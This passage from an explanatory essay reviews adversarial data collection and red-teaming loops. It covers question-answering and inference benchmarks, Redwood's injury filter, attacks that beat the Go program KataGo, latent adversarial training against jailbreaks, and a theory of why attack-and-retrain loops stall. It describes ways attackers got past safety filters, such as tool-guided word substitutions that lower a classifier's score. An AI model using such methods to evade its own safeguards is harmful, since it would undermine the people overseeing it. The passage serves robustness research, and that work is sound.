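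The questions changed much as premise 1 predicts. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of those that beat BiDAF asked for a comparison, such as which of two people took office first, but only one of those that beat BERT and three of those that beat RoBERTa did. BERT and RoBERTa, the stronger models, were better at comparisons, and their attackers relied more on questions that needed several steps of inference or knowledge from outside the passage.

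Yet the different questions were about equally useful for training RoBERTa. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, it scored 22 out of 100 on questions designed to beat it. Training instead on 10,000 questions that had beaten RoBERTa raised its score to 41, and training on questions that had beaten the much weaker BiDAF raised it to 40. This suggests that the people attacking the two models found some of the same kinds of failure.

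In another experiment in *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies of BERT correctly answered about 20 percent of the questions that the original had got wrong, and the new copies of RoBERTa about 16 percent. Some successful attacks therefore exploit chance weaknesses from a single training run. Retraining from scratch will seem to fix these attacks even if the new data teaches the model nothing, and the new copy will have chance weaknesses of its own. To guard against such weaknesses in rounds two and three, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of their model and picked one at random for each attempt.

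### Adversarial and ordinary data compared

None of these experiments shows what the developers would have gained by spending the same effort on ordinary examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool. Each of the three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote about 50,000 questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

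The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, for example, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT got 22 percent exactly right, compared with 13 percent for one trained on ordinary questions. On 12 other question-answering datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT's scores were significantly higher with it on nine of them, and the difference was more than ten percentage points on six. Adversarial data often helped on DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

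Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether training questions need to succeed in fooling a model, or only be written with that aim. From the questions people wrote to fool BERT, they made one training set of those that had succeeded and another of the same size chosen at random. Training on the random set usually gave better results. On SQuAD, a widely used reading test, RoBERTa scored 65 percent after training on the random set, 60 percent after training on the successful questions, and 66 percent after training on ordinary questions. This is awkward for red-teaming loops, which usually keep only the attacks that worked.

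The experiment covered only one round of collection. Its results are evidence against the idea that training on a batch of successful attacks makes a model generally better, but the benefits of adversarial data might take more rounds to appear.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues argued that each round covers only some of the skills a task requires, so the benefit should build up over many rounds. Running a large collection for years was impractical, so they tested this idea on just ten paragraphs from old books on science, history, biography and fiction. They collected enough examples about each paragraph that a model could improve quickly from one round to the next.

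Workers in the static arm attacked a fixed RoBERTa model, and those in the dynamic arm attacked a copy that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers in a third arm had no model to fool. Each arm collected 11,000 sentences over 20 rounds, and no worker could join more than one arm. Workers attacking a model saw its answer after every sentence and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it and passed checking. At least three other people labelled each sentence. After checking, between 6,900 and 7,700 sentences remained in each arm, and the researchers trained on all of them, whether or not they had fooled a model.

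The attack success rate fell only in the dynamic arm. All three arms ran at the same times of day, so a general decline in the workers' effort can't explain the fall.

To test the models, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without interacting with a model. They removed 21 that people found ambiguous. The model trained on ordinary data scored highest over the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off while the others kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4 percent accuracy and made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79 percent accuracy for the ordinary-data model. The model trained on static data finished between them. All the differences were statistically significant.

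This fits the disappointing result of Kaushik and colleagues, who stopped after one round. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of hard, varied examples is difficult to learn from, but that the variety becomes useful once there are enough examples. Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the researchers still considered dynamic examples better value because ordinary data had stopped helping.

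The dynamic data also helped ALBERT, a different model that had played no part in the collection. ALBERT scored 69.1 percent before training on any of the new data, 83.1 percent after training on the ordinary sentences, 84.6 percent with the static ones and 85.8 percent with the dynamic ones. The order is the same as for RoBERTa, but the dynamic data gave ALBERT only about 16 percent fewer errors than the ordinary data did. Some of RoBERTa's 26 percent reduction therefore seems to reflect its particular weaknesses, which the workers had probed for 20 rounds.

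The advantage disappeared outside the ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues tried their final models on HANS, which tests whether a model judges a sentence by how many words it shares with the passage, and on the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which uses kinds of text missing from that dataset's training examples. The models from all three arms did about as well as the original model had before the 20 rounds. This is particularly surprising for HANS, because the dynamic data contained fewer examples that reward counting shared words. The models appear to have learned a lot about the ten paragraphs but little that carried over to inference in general.

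### What levelling off means here

Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on held-out examples was beginning to level off, even with more data. Workers were still finding attacks that fooled the model in round 20. The model also got nearly 16 in 100 test sentences wrong, while people got about 7 wrong.

There are at least three possible reasons, and the experiment can't fully separate them. One is that the task was small. Each arm collected 1,100 sentences about each paragraph, and there may not be many more useful things to say about a few lines on yellow fever or Michael Faraday's childhood. If so, a loop with thousands of passages could keep improving for much longer. But the workers weren't just repeating themselves. The grammar of their sentences became steadily more complex over the rounds in the dynamic arm, while it stayed about the same in the other two. A sentence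 with more complex grammar can still use an old strategy, though, and nobody labelled the sentences by strategy in each round, so it is unclear how many new kinds of failure the later rounds contained.

Another possibility is that RoBERTa had learned about as much as it could. The ALBERT result supports this only modestly, because switching models closed less than a fifth of the gap to human accuracy. But ALBERT was similar to RoBERTa in age and design, so a much stronger model might have learned more from the same sentences.

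The crowdworkers who wrote the training sentences may also have missed failures that specialists knew about. Researchers, some of them experts in the weaknesses of inference models, wrote the test. If the remaining errors were of kinds that crowdworkers seldom think of, another 20 rounds with the same workforce might have changed little, which would mean premise 4 fails. Kiela and colleagues expected experts to matter more as models improved. They predicted that linguists would fool the models far more often than crowdworkers, who succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI.

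The figure of 20 rounds therefore doesn't carry over to a general-purpose assistant. Ten fixed paragraphs with yes-or-no answers are an unusually small space to search, so a loop of attack and retraining should level off sooner there than in open conversation. Even so, after 20 rounds of successful retraining, the model still made more than twice as many errors as people.

### Drift towards odd cases

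Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building test sets only from examples that a model gets wrong. A reading test should cover every skill that reading requires, but discarding whatever the current model answers correctly removes the skills it has already mastered. The remaining examples are less varied than the original set and concentrate on that model's particular mistakes. A new model could then score well merely by making different mistakes, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose them.

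Wallace and colleagues raised the same worry about training data, since attackers might settle on a narrow set of unusual sentences that are hard for the model. To address it, they measured the variety of equal numbers of sentences from each arm.

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
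| Similarity to nearest neighbour (0–100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

The dynamic sentences were the most varied on all three measures, so the attackers were not just reusing a few templates. The gap in similarity is small, though, and longer sentences naturally contain more distinct words. The measures also cover only wording, while Bowman and Dahl's complaint is about missing skills. A collection could use a rich vocabulary and still contain hardly any examples of something the model already did well.

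Kaushik and colleagues' data contains such a gap. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". Of the same number that had fooled BERT, 50 did, probably because BERT was good at finding dates and the attackers noticed. In a random sample of everything the attackers wrote, including their failures, the number was 103. Most of the drop therefore came from discarding the failed attempts, and the rest from the attackers' efforts to fool the model.

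This may explain why Wallace and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem, since they trained on every sentence that passed checking. Nie and colleagues did find that verified model-fooling examples were much more valuable for training than unverified ones. But they measured this on Adversarial NLI itself, and a model trained on successful attacks should do well on a test made of successful attacks. In *Beat the AI*, BERT and RoBERTa got worse at ordinary questions when trained only on questions that had beaten the stronger models, but adding the original training set removed nearly all of the loss. Developers can therefore counter the drift easily by keeping the old data in the training set, as most loops do.

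Changing the writers' instructions may help too. In sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive or negative, Kiela and colleagues found that workers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied sentences than workers who invented their own. Kaushik and colleagues similarly suggest giving people an ordinary question and asking them to alter it until the model fails.

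Bowman and Dahl still see a role for adversarial testing. They would keep an ordinary test for routine use and hold occasional contests to measure how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each of several systems. The effort needed to find an attack bears more directly on premise 5 than a score on a stored collection of old attacks.

### Longer loops with human attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds, compared with four in the collection of Vidgen and colleagues. By then, Kiela and colleagues had opened a fourth round of Adversarial NLI on their Dynabench platform. Workers in that round faced two models of different designs, so that the examples would be less closely tied to the faults of one. Wallace and colleagues called for similarly long experiments on other tasks and with many more passages. A mathematical theory of such loops suggests that progress can stall after as few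 as three rounds.

In the later loops at DeepMind and Meta, people attacked chatbots, over several months in Meta's case. The published results don't compare dynamic, static and ordinary data round by round, so they don't show whether dynamic data would have kept its advantage in a thirtieth or fortieth round.

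## Whether retraining repairs a kind of failure or only the examples

Wallace and colleagues' model still made mistakes after 20 rounds of retraining, and we can't tell from their data whether these were new kinds of mistake or old kinds that retraining had failed to remove. Premise 2 is that retraining removes the kind of failure as well as the collected examples. The best evidence on this premise comes from a filter for violent fiction and a program that plays the board game Go, because researchers attacked both again after retraining.

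### Three levels of repair

Suppose the chat filter has been trained on 200 insults that say someone lacks a virtue. It may have learned to recognize only those examples or that kind of insult in general, and each possibility needs a different test.

| What retraining repaired | What the filter learned | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | To block those 200 messages | Replay the old attacks |
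| The strategy | To block negated compliments in any wording | Make fresh attacks that use the same strategy |
| The underlying weakness | To read whole messages instead of scoring each word separately | Let someone study the retrained filter and attack it however they like |

Replaying old attacks is easy but proves little, since a model can pass by memorising them. Fresh attacks are a better test, though the result depends on how hard the testers search. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained model resisted nearly all the held-out prompts but failed on many from a new search. The hardest test is an attacker who studies the retrained model, but even that can't prove that the weakness has gone, because an expert who fails for a week might succeed with more time.

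Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language filters fell between the first two levels, because they caught only 50 to 70 percent of the held-out insults from the latest round used to train them.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to build a system that never made one particular mistake. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a deliberately simple task, in which the system had to add a fourth sentence to three sentences of a story without introducing a new injury to anyone. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a filter with 304 million parameters estimated the chance that each one introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried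 another, up to 100 times.

The researchers trained a baseline filter on 166,210 story snippets and then ran three rounds of attack, using a different method in each:

- In round one, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand, aiming for a filter score below 5 percent.
- In round two, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the filter.
- In round three, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much they would lower the score.

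The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training snippets, although people judged only 21 percent of the paraphrases to be injurious. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on all the attacks so far, and removed an equal number of the original snippets so that no filter benefited from having more data.

For the final tests, the researchers set a much stricter threshold. People compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the researchers chose the lowest threshold that didn't make the stories noticeably worse. The system then rejected any sentence that the filter gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being injurious. At that level, the filters also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

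Contractors then attacked the filters again, without knowing which one they faced. The table compares the baseline with the filter trained on all three rounds. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Baseline filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
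| Injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences on ordinary stories | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

After retraining, attackers using familiar methods needed about twice as long to succeed, so retraining did more than block the collected examples. On ordinary stories, however, each filter missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of about 100,000, so the difference between the filters is well within chance. The baseline was already this reliable before anyone attacked it, and Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict threshold.

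They also replayed the successful attacks on each filter against the other three. The final filter resisted attacks designed for its predecessors. Attacks designed for the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. The number of failure modes that retraining introduces or reintroduces, $b_t$, therefore seems to have been small, and the main problem was that retraining closed so few existing ones.

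The contractors' successful attacks also became milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each filter without knowing which filter they had beaten. The worst attack on the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst one on the final filter only implied that someone's father had died. But another attempt by one of the researchers, using the same tool, produced a more serious example in about an hour: a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by a long, irrelevant clause about ships and spies. The contractors' milder examples therefore didn't show that the serious failures were gone.

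### What the researchers later took back

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler published a retrospective for the team, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they "fell well short of that target". They now considered their original blog post "too positive". Retraining had neither reduced the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated flagrant failures. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to construct another example of an instant death, to which the filter gave a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious.

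A follow-up check also made the repair look shallower. The team tested the filter on rewrites from round three that they had kept out of training. People had labelled about two thirds of these injurious, but with a threshold of 50 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the filter passed more than 99 percent of the rewrites as harmless. It had apparently learned to score such snippets just high enough for the 0.2 percent threshold to catch them, without learning to recognise the injuries.

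The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to spot signs of their attacks. For instance, snippets rewritten with the tool often contain stilted word substitutions, and a filter can learn to flag stilted prose without getting any better at recognizing injuries. Such a filter would resist new attacks made with the same tool but do no better on ordinary stories, which fits the results in the table.

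In the retrospective, the team blames several choices that a later project could change. Contractors were instructed to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, which encouraged borderline cases over serious ones. The researchers updated the target filter only once during round three, so contractors could keep reusing simple tactics. Frequent retraining on many small batches might have taught the filter those tactics quickly and forced contractors to try others. The filter may also have been too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team therefore regarded the project as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, but not as proof that adversarial training fails.

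### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak play

Experiments with Go avoid two of these problems. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, plays far better than any human, so a lack of ability is a less plausible explanation for its failures. The rules also determine who has won, so nobody has to judge borderline cases.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move and reaches superhuman strength at about 64 search steps per move.

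Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With this trick it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

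The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and trained a new adversary against the protected version. This adversary lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7 percent of games against the protected KataGo using 4,096 search steps, and 72 percent against the original KataGo using ten million. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

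A hand-written rule, not retraining, made the passing trick against KataGo impossible. Blocking that trick led to a different kind of attack, the cyclic attack, which uses rings of stones. KataGo's developer could not write such a simple rule against rings and turned to retraining. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08 percent at first, a few tenths of a percent later) began from positions showing the cyclic attack.

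In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked these retrained versions and also ran nine rounds of their own retraining and attack. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off. KataGo played 18 percent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo until the adversary won most games at a chosen search level or the round's computing budget ran out.

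The table gives the main results, with the original attack for comparison. The last column shows the adversary's training computation as a share of its target's. If the adversary started from an earlier one, its figure includes the computation used to train that earlier adversary.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's strategy | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
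| 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic variant | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
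| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Another separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 91% | 9% |

Retraining did very well on the replay test. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December version to the training data. By May, the cyclic variant's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack's from 91 to 0 percent. In the nine-round loop, each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it trained on, given 256 search steps. With a reasonable amount of search, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too.

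New attacks using the same strategy undid most of the improvement from retraining. The larger cyclic variant beat the May 2024 version after 293 additional GPU-days of computation, starting from an existing adversary. That is less than 1 percent of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train its target.

### Partial protection and its price

Retraining made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The original cyclic attack had won 97 percent of games at 4,096 search steps, but the two separately trained adversaries won only 4 and 5 percent, and their training had stopped making progress. Tseng and colleagues warn against concluding too much from this plateau, because the original adversary had made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary also won 42 percent of games at 65,536 steps, so deep search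 could still be beaten.

To measure this kind of partial repair, they propose comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of the system it beats. In simplified form, for a version $v$ of the program with a fixed amount of search,

$$\rho(v) = \frac{\text{least computation that trains an adversary to win half its games against } v}{\text{computation used to train } v}$$

If $\rho$ rises from round to round, attacks are taking more compute relative to what was used to train the system, even if they never become impossible. $\rho$ can't exceed 1, because anyone who uses as much compute as the developers did can train an equal player and win half the time. Experiments give only an upper limit on $\rho$, since a better method of attack might need less compute. At 4,096 steps, the limit in the table rises from 10 percent for the original KataGo to 26 percent after nine rounds, so the known attacks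 still took only about a quarter of the compute used to train their target.

### New attacks or variants

Whether these experiments found new attacks depends on how finely one distinguishes between attacks. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked, described "several qualitatively new adversarial strategies". But a revised version of the paper describes most of the reliable attacks as forms of the same cyclic attack.

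The revised description fits the games better. All nine adversaries in the loop captured a ring, but they varied its size and position and, above all, the shape of the group inside it. The second adversary built a very large inner group, while the fourth to sixth built small ones at the edge of their own territory. These differences hardly matter to a human, since an amateur who knows to capture the inner group before the adversary captures the ring can beat all nine. But KataGo had to learn its defence against each variant almost from scratch. The loop kept producing new attacks under the functional test, which counts an attack as new if it beats a model trained on all earlier rounds, but it produced no new strategies.

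The gift attack is the clearest exception, since it has nothing to do with rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The weakness may not be new, though. KataGo's developer checked older versions of the program and found that they misjudged the same positions.

Each adversary in the loop started from the previous one, which could have kept the attacks similar. To check this, Tseng and colleagues started one of their separate adversaries from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and this adversary still learned a cyclic attack. That starting point doesn't always lead to a cyclic attack, because the gift attack had come from it too.

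Changing the network design did not remove the ring weakness either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to assess. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and an adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 steps. The original adversary, which had never played this program, still won 2.5 percent of games at 512 steps. The researchers now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom encounter a ring, and so may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

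These results are discouraging for premise 2, especially because Go should favour the defender. It has few legal moves compared with the number of possible sentences, and defending against the attack doesn't require a program to play worse in other games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that more open-ended systems will probably be harder to protect. That doesn't strictly follow, because a novice can learn to watch for rings from one sentence of advice, which a language model can read and KataGo can't. But many published defences that resist a fixed set of attacks fail once attackers adapt to them, and Tseng and colleagues report in the 2025 version of the Go paper that none of their three defences withstood adaptive attacks.

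A repair can itself become a target. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and repaired the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid experiment, the attackers began to target the newly added defence. Only some of the repairs held. Defenders got no credit for stopping attacks that fail even on an undefended robot. The experiment covers only one run on each robot. The agents also changed code instead of retraining a network, which probably makes the new defence easier to identify and attack.

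### Training on disturbed representations

Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 processor-days to train KataGo to defend itself and 5,114, about 18 times as many, to train the adversaries. Because defending against any known attack took little compute, they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully, provided developers could find the attacks with less compute. One method they propose is *latent adversarial training*, which doesn't search for inputs.

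A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, its internal representations, and passes them through a series of layers before producing a reply. A successful attack has to change those numbers in a way that leads to a harmful reply. Latent adversarial training changes them directly, then trains the model to reply safely despite the disturbance. Nobody has to find a prompt that would cause the same change. For a prompt with a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$, the training objective is

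$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\| < c} \; \big[ L_\theta(y, \delta) - L_\theta(\tilde{y}, \delta) \big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for the disturbance and $c$ for its maximum size. The loss $L_\theta$ is high when the disturbed model gives a reply low probability. The inner step finds the disturbance that most favours the harmful reply over the harmless one, and the outer step adjusts the weights to make the disturbed model favour the harmless reply. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares its own defence with this method. Its implementation of the method disturbs the model at four depths, finds each disturbance in 16 small steps and fine-tunes the model for 500 steps in total.

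One disturbance is meant to stand in for many different attacks. If role-play, ciphers and flattery all push the model's representations in a similar direction, training against that direction could repair the weakness they share. A replay test cannot show robustness to failures the developers had not foreseen, but *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) cites earlier work by Casper and colleagues as showing that the method significantly improves it, including against novel attacks and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

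The objective above requires a harmful reply for each prompt, so developers must know what behaviour they want to prevent. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes an untargeted version for unforeseen behaviour, in which the disturbance pushes the model away from the correct reply. The researchers apply it to models that answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another, and so fail to generalise from an example to its paraphrases.

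*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements from a personality questionnaire, which resemble attacks even less. The disturbances push the model to agree with undesirable statements. The rationale is that models represent broad concepts more abstractly in their inner layers, so changes made there may last longer than changes learned from particular inputs. If so, the method would help with premise 3, that repairs survive later training, as well as premise 2.

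A variant that needs less computation adds random disturbances instead of searching for the worst one. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), researchers apply them to the layers they found most vulnerable, fine-tune the model for only 20 steps, and blend the result with the original model to limit any loss of ability. They test safety on held-out examples from their own benchmark of such disturbances. Among the three levels, this is a test against fresh attacks of a known kind, and success wouldn't show that the model can resist a person who has studied it.

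In 2024, Li and colleagues ran a test of that harder kind, in which the human red teamers at Scale AI attacked four defences. One of these, listed as LAT, was latent adversarial training. It held up well against automated attacks, but people broke it on three quarters of the requests. Their longer conversations may have moved the model's representations further than the disturbances in training did, or in directions that training had not covered. Allowing larger disturbances might help, but it would also train the model against internal states that no real conversation produces, which might make it less useful. The method greatly reduces the computation needed to generate attacks during training, but developers still need inventive attackers to find out whether it has worked.

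## Why progress can stall: the three-round limit and forgetting

Premise 3 is that a repair lasts through later training. The chat filter's developers wouldn't notice a lost repair unless someone tried the old insults again. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that a loop of attack and retraining can stall after as few as three rounds, even if the attackers find every error. They attribute this to a kind of forgetting.

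### The loop as a mathematical model

Let $D$ be the distribution of all the inputs that matter, each with a correct label, and let $D_0$ be the ordinary data that the developers start with. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. A learner trains a model $h_t$ on the current mixture of data, $D_t$. The model gets at most a share $\varepsilon$ of that mixture wrong.
2. Annotators find every input in $D$ that $h_t$ gets wrong. These errors form a new batch, $\bar{D}_t$.
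3. The organisers mix the ordinary data with all the batches so far, usually in equal parts, to make the next mixture:

$$D_{t+1} = \text{mix}(D_0, \bar{D}_0, \bar{D}_1, \dots, \bar{D}_t)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner gets at least 90 percent of its training mixture right, however hard the mixture becomes. The theory assumes that a model with no errors exists, so $\varepsilon$ reflects the limits of training rather than of the task. The aim is to bring the error on $D$ far below $\varepsilon$, because the inputs that matter most may all lie in the 10 percent that the first model gets wrong. The procedure outputs a majority vote among all the models trained.

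Shirali and colleagues count the first model, trained only on ordinary data, as a round, so their three rounds contain two cycles of attack and retraining.

### Why three models are enough for a perfect learner

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, no model repeats an error that the annotators have already found, because that error is in its training data. So no two models share an error. Since their errors don't overlap, at most $1/\alpha$ models can get more than a share $\alpha$ of the inputs wrong. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 20 models can have an error rate above 5 percent, however long the loop runs, though the latest model could be one of them.

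A majority vote of three models avoids this uncertainty. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the models are wrong about the same input, and no two models share an error, so the vote is always correct.

### Three rounds with an imperfect learner

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the ordinary data match the target, so that $D_0 = D$. The first model gets up to 10 percent of the inputs wrong. The second trains on a mixture of half ordinary data and half inputs the first model got wrong. It can get up to 10 percent of the whole mixture wrong, so it could get 20 percent of either half wrong if it made no mistakes on the other. The third trains on three equal parts and could likewise get 30 percent of any one part wrong.

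The vote's error is at most the sum of the overlaps between pairs of models. The second model may repeat a share $2\varepsilon$ of the first model's errors, and the third may repeat a share $3\varepsilon$ of either earlier model's errors. Since the second model may itself be wrong on a share $2\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the sum is

$$2\varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon + 3\varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon + 3\varepsilon \cdot 2\varepsilon = 11\varepsilon^2.$$

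For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 11 percent, which is no better than a single model. But the sum includes worst cases that can't all happen together. The second model can't get 20 percent of both halves wrong, because 20 percent of one half already accounts for its full 10 percent error. If we count each model's allowed error only once, the same inequalities give at most $6\varepsilon^2$, or 6 percent. The gain is clearer for a better learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where even the looser bound is 0.11 percent, about a ninth of a single model's error.

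If the ordinary data differ from the target, the published bound grows by $8\varepsilon$ times a measure of the difference. The error therefore stays of order $\varepsilon^2$ only if that measure is at most about $\varepsilon$.

### The worst case, and where forgetting comes in

More rounds may not help much. For any number of rounds from three up, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote's error never falls below $\varepsilon^2/8$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the construction works as follows.

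Suppose there are 800 equally likely messages, and each of the first 20 models gets 20 of them wrong. Nineteen of those errors are unique to that model, and the twentieth is a message that every model gets wrong. The annotators report this shared message every time, but it makes up only 5 percent of each batch. The learner is allowed to get 10 percent of its mixture wrong, so it never has to fix the message. Because every model makes this error, no vote among them can correct it, and the error rate stays at 1/800, or 0.125 percent.

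The supply of fresh messages would eventually run out, so later models have to repeat old errors, which forgetting makes possible. After 20 models, each old batch makes up less than 5 percent of the training mixture. The 21st model can therefore repeat all 20 of the first model's errors and add less than 5 percent to its error rate on that mixture. It also gets the shared message wrong in the other batches, which adds just under another 5 percent, so its total error rate stays within the allowed limit. The 22nd model can then repeat the second model's errors, and so on indefinitely.

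The 21st model makes nineteen errors that the models in between had avoided. The shared message isn't a case of forgetting, because no model ever learned it. Forgetting explains how the loop can run forever without the models having to improve, but the floor would exist in the first 20 rounds even without forgetting. Both effects occur because the learner can ignore anything that makes up a small enough share of its training data.

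Changing the weights of the batches or of the votes doesn't remove the floor, because for any choice of weights a similar bad case exists. Weighting individual inputs can remove it. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues analyse a design based on *boosting*, a technique that gives extra weight to each input the combined model still gets wrong. After $t$ updates, its error is at most

$$e^{-(1-2\varepsilon)^2 t/2}.$$

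With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this falls below 0.125 percent after 21 updates. They consider the design impractical because it requires sampling from the whole target distribution and recalculating the weights over every possible input.

### Random labels

People sometimes mislabel an input or disagree about its label. To represent this, Shirali and colleagues assign random labels to a share $\delta$ of the inputs. No model can predict these labels better than a coin toss would.

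Suppose $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first model gets half of the randomly labelled inputs wrong, which is 10 percent of all inputs. Its errors on the rest add at most another 10 percent, so at least half of the first batch of errors has random labels. The organisers then mix this batch equally with ordinary data, which raises the share of random labels in the training data from 20 to at least 35 percent. A better learner makes this worse, since with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, at least five sixths of the batch and more than half of the new mixture have random labels.

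When $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the general theorem shows that random labels keep at least a constant share of the mixture for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon$. For the first $\delta/\varepsilon$ rounds, the proof guarantees a share of only one eighteenth, or about 5.6 percent. The result is therefore striking only if few of the labels were random at the start, such as 1 percent rather than 20 percent.

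Red teaming is prone to this problem because people often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Having several people check each attack removes many mistakes but can't settle real disagreements. A model trained on too many disputed examples may do worse on the clear ones.

### Adding a second layer

A vote of three models reduces the error to order $\varepsilon^2$, so it seems natural to treat that vote as a better learner and run the loop again with it. Annotators collect the first vote's errors, and three more models train on a mixture that includes those errors. The process continues until there are three votes, built from nine models, and a final vote combines them. The stages must run one after another because annotators working on separate loops might return the same errors.

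Shirali and colleagues show that a second layer reduces the error to order $\varepsilon^3$ and, in the worst case, no further. Squaring the error again would have given order $\varepsilon^4$. The table gives their bounds for the case where the ordinary data match the target.

| | Formula | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, error at most | $\varepsilon$ | 10% | 1% |
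| Vote of three models, error at most | $11\varepsilon^2$ | 11% | 0.11% |
| Worst case for one layer, any number of rounds | $\varepsilon^2/8$ | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
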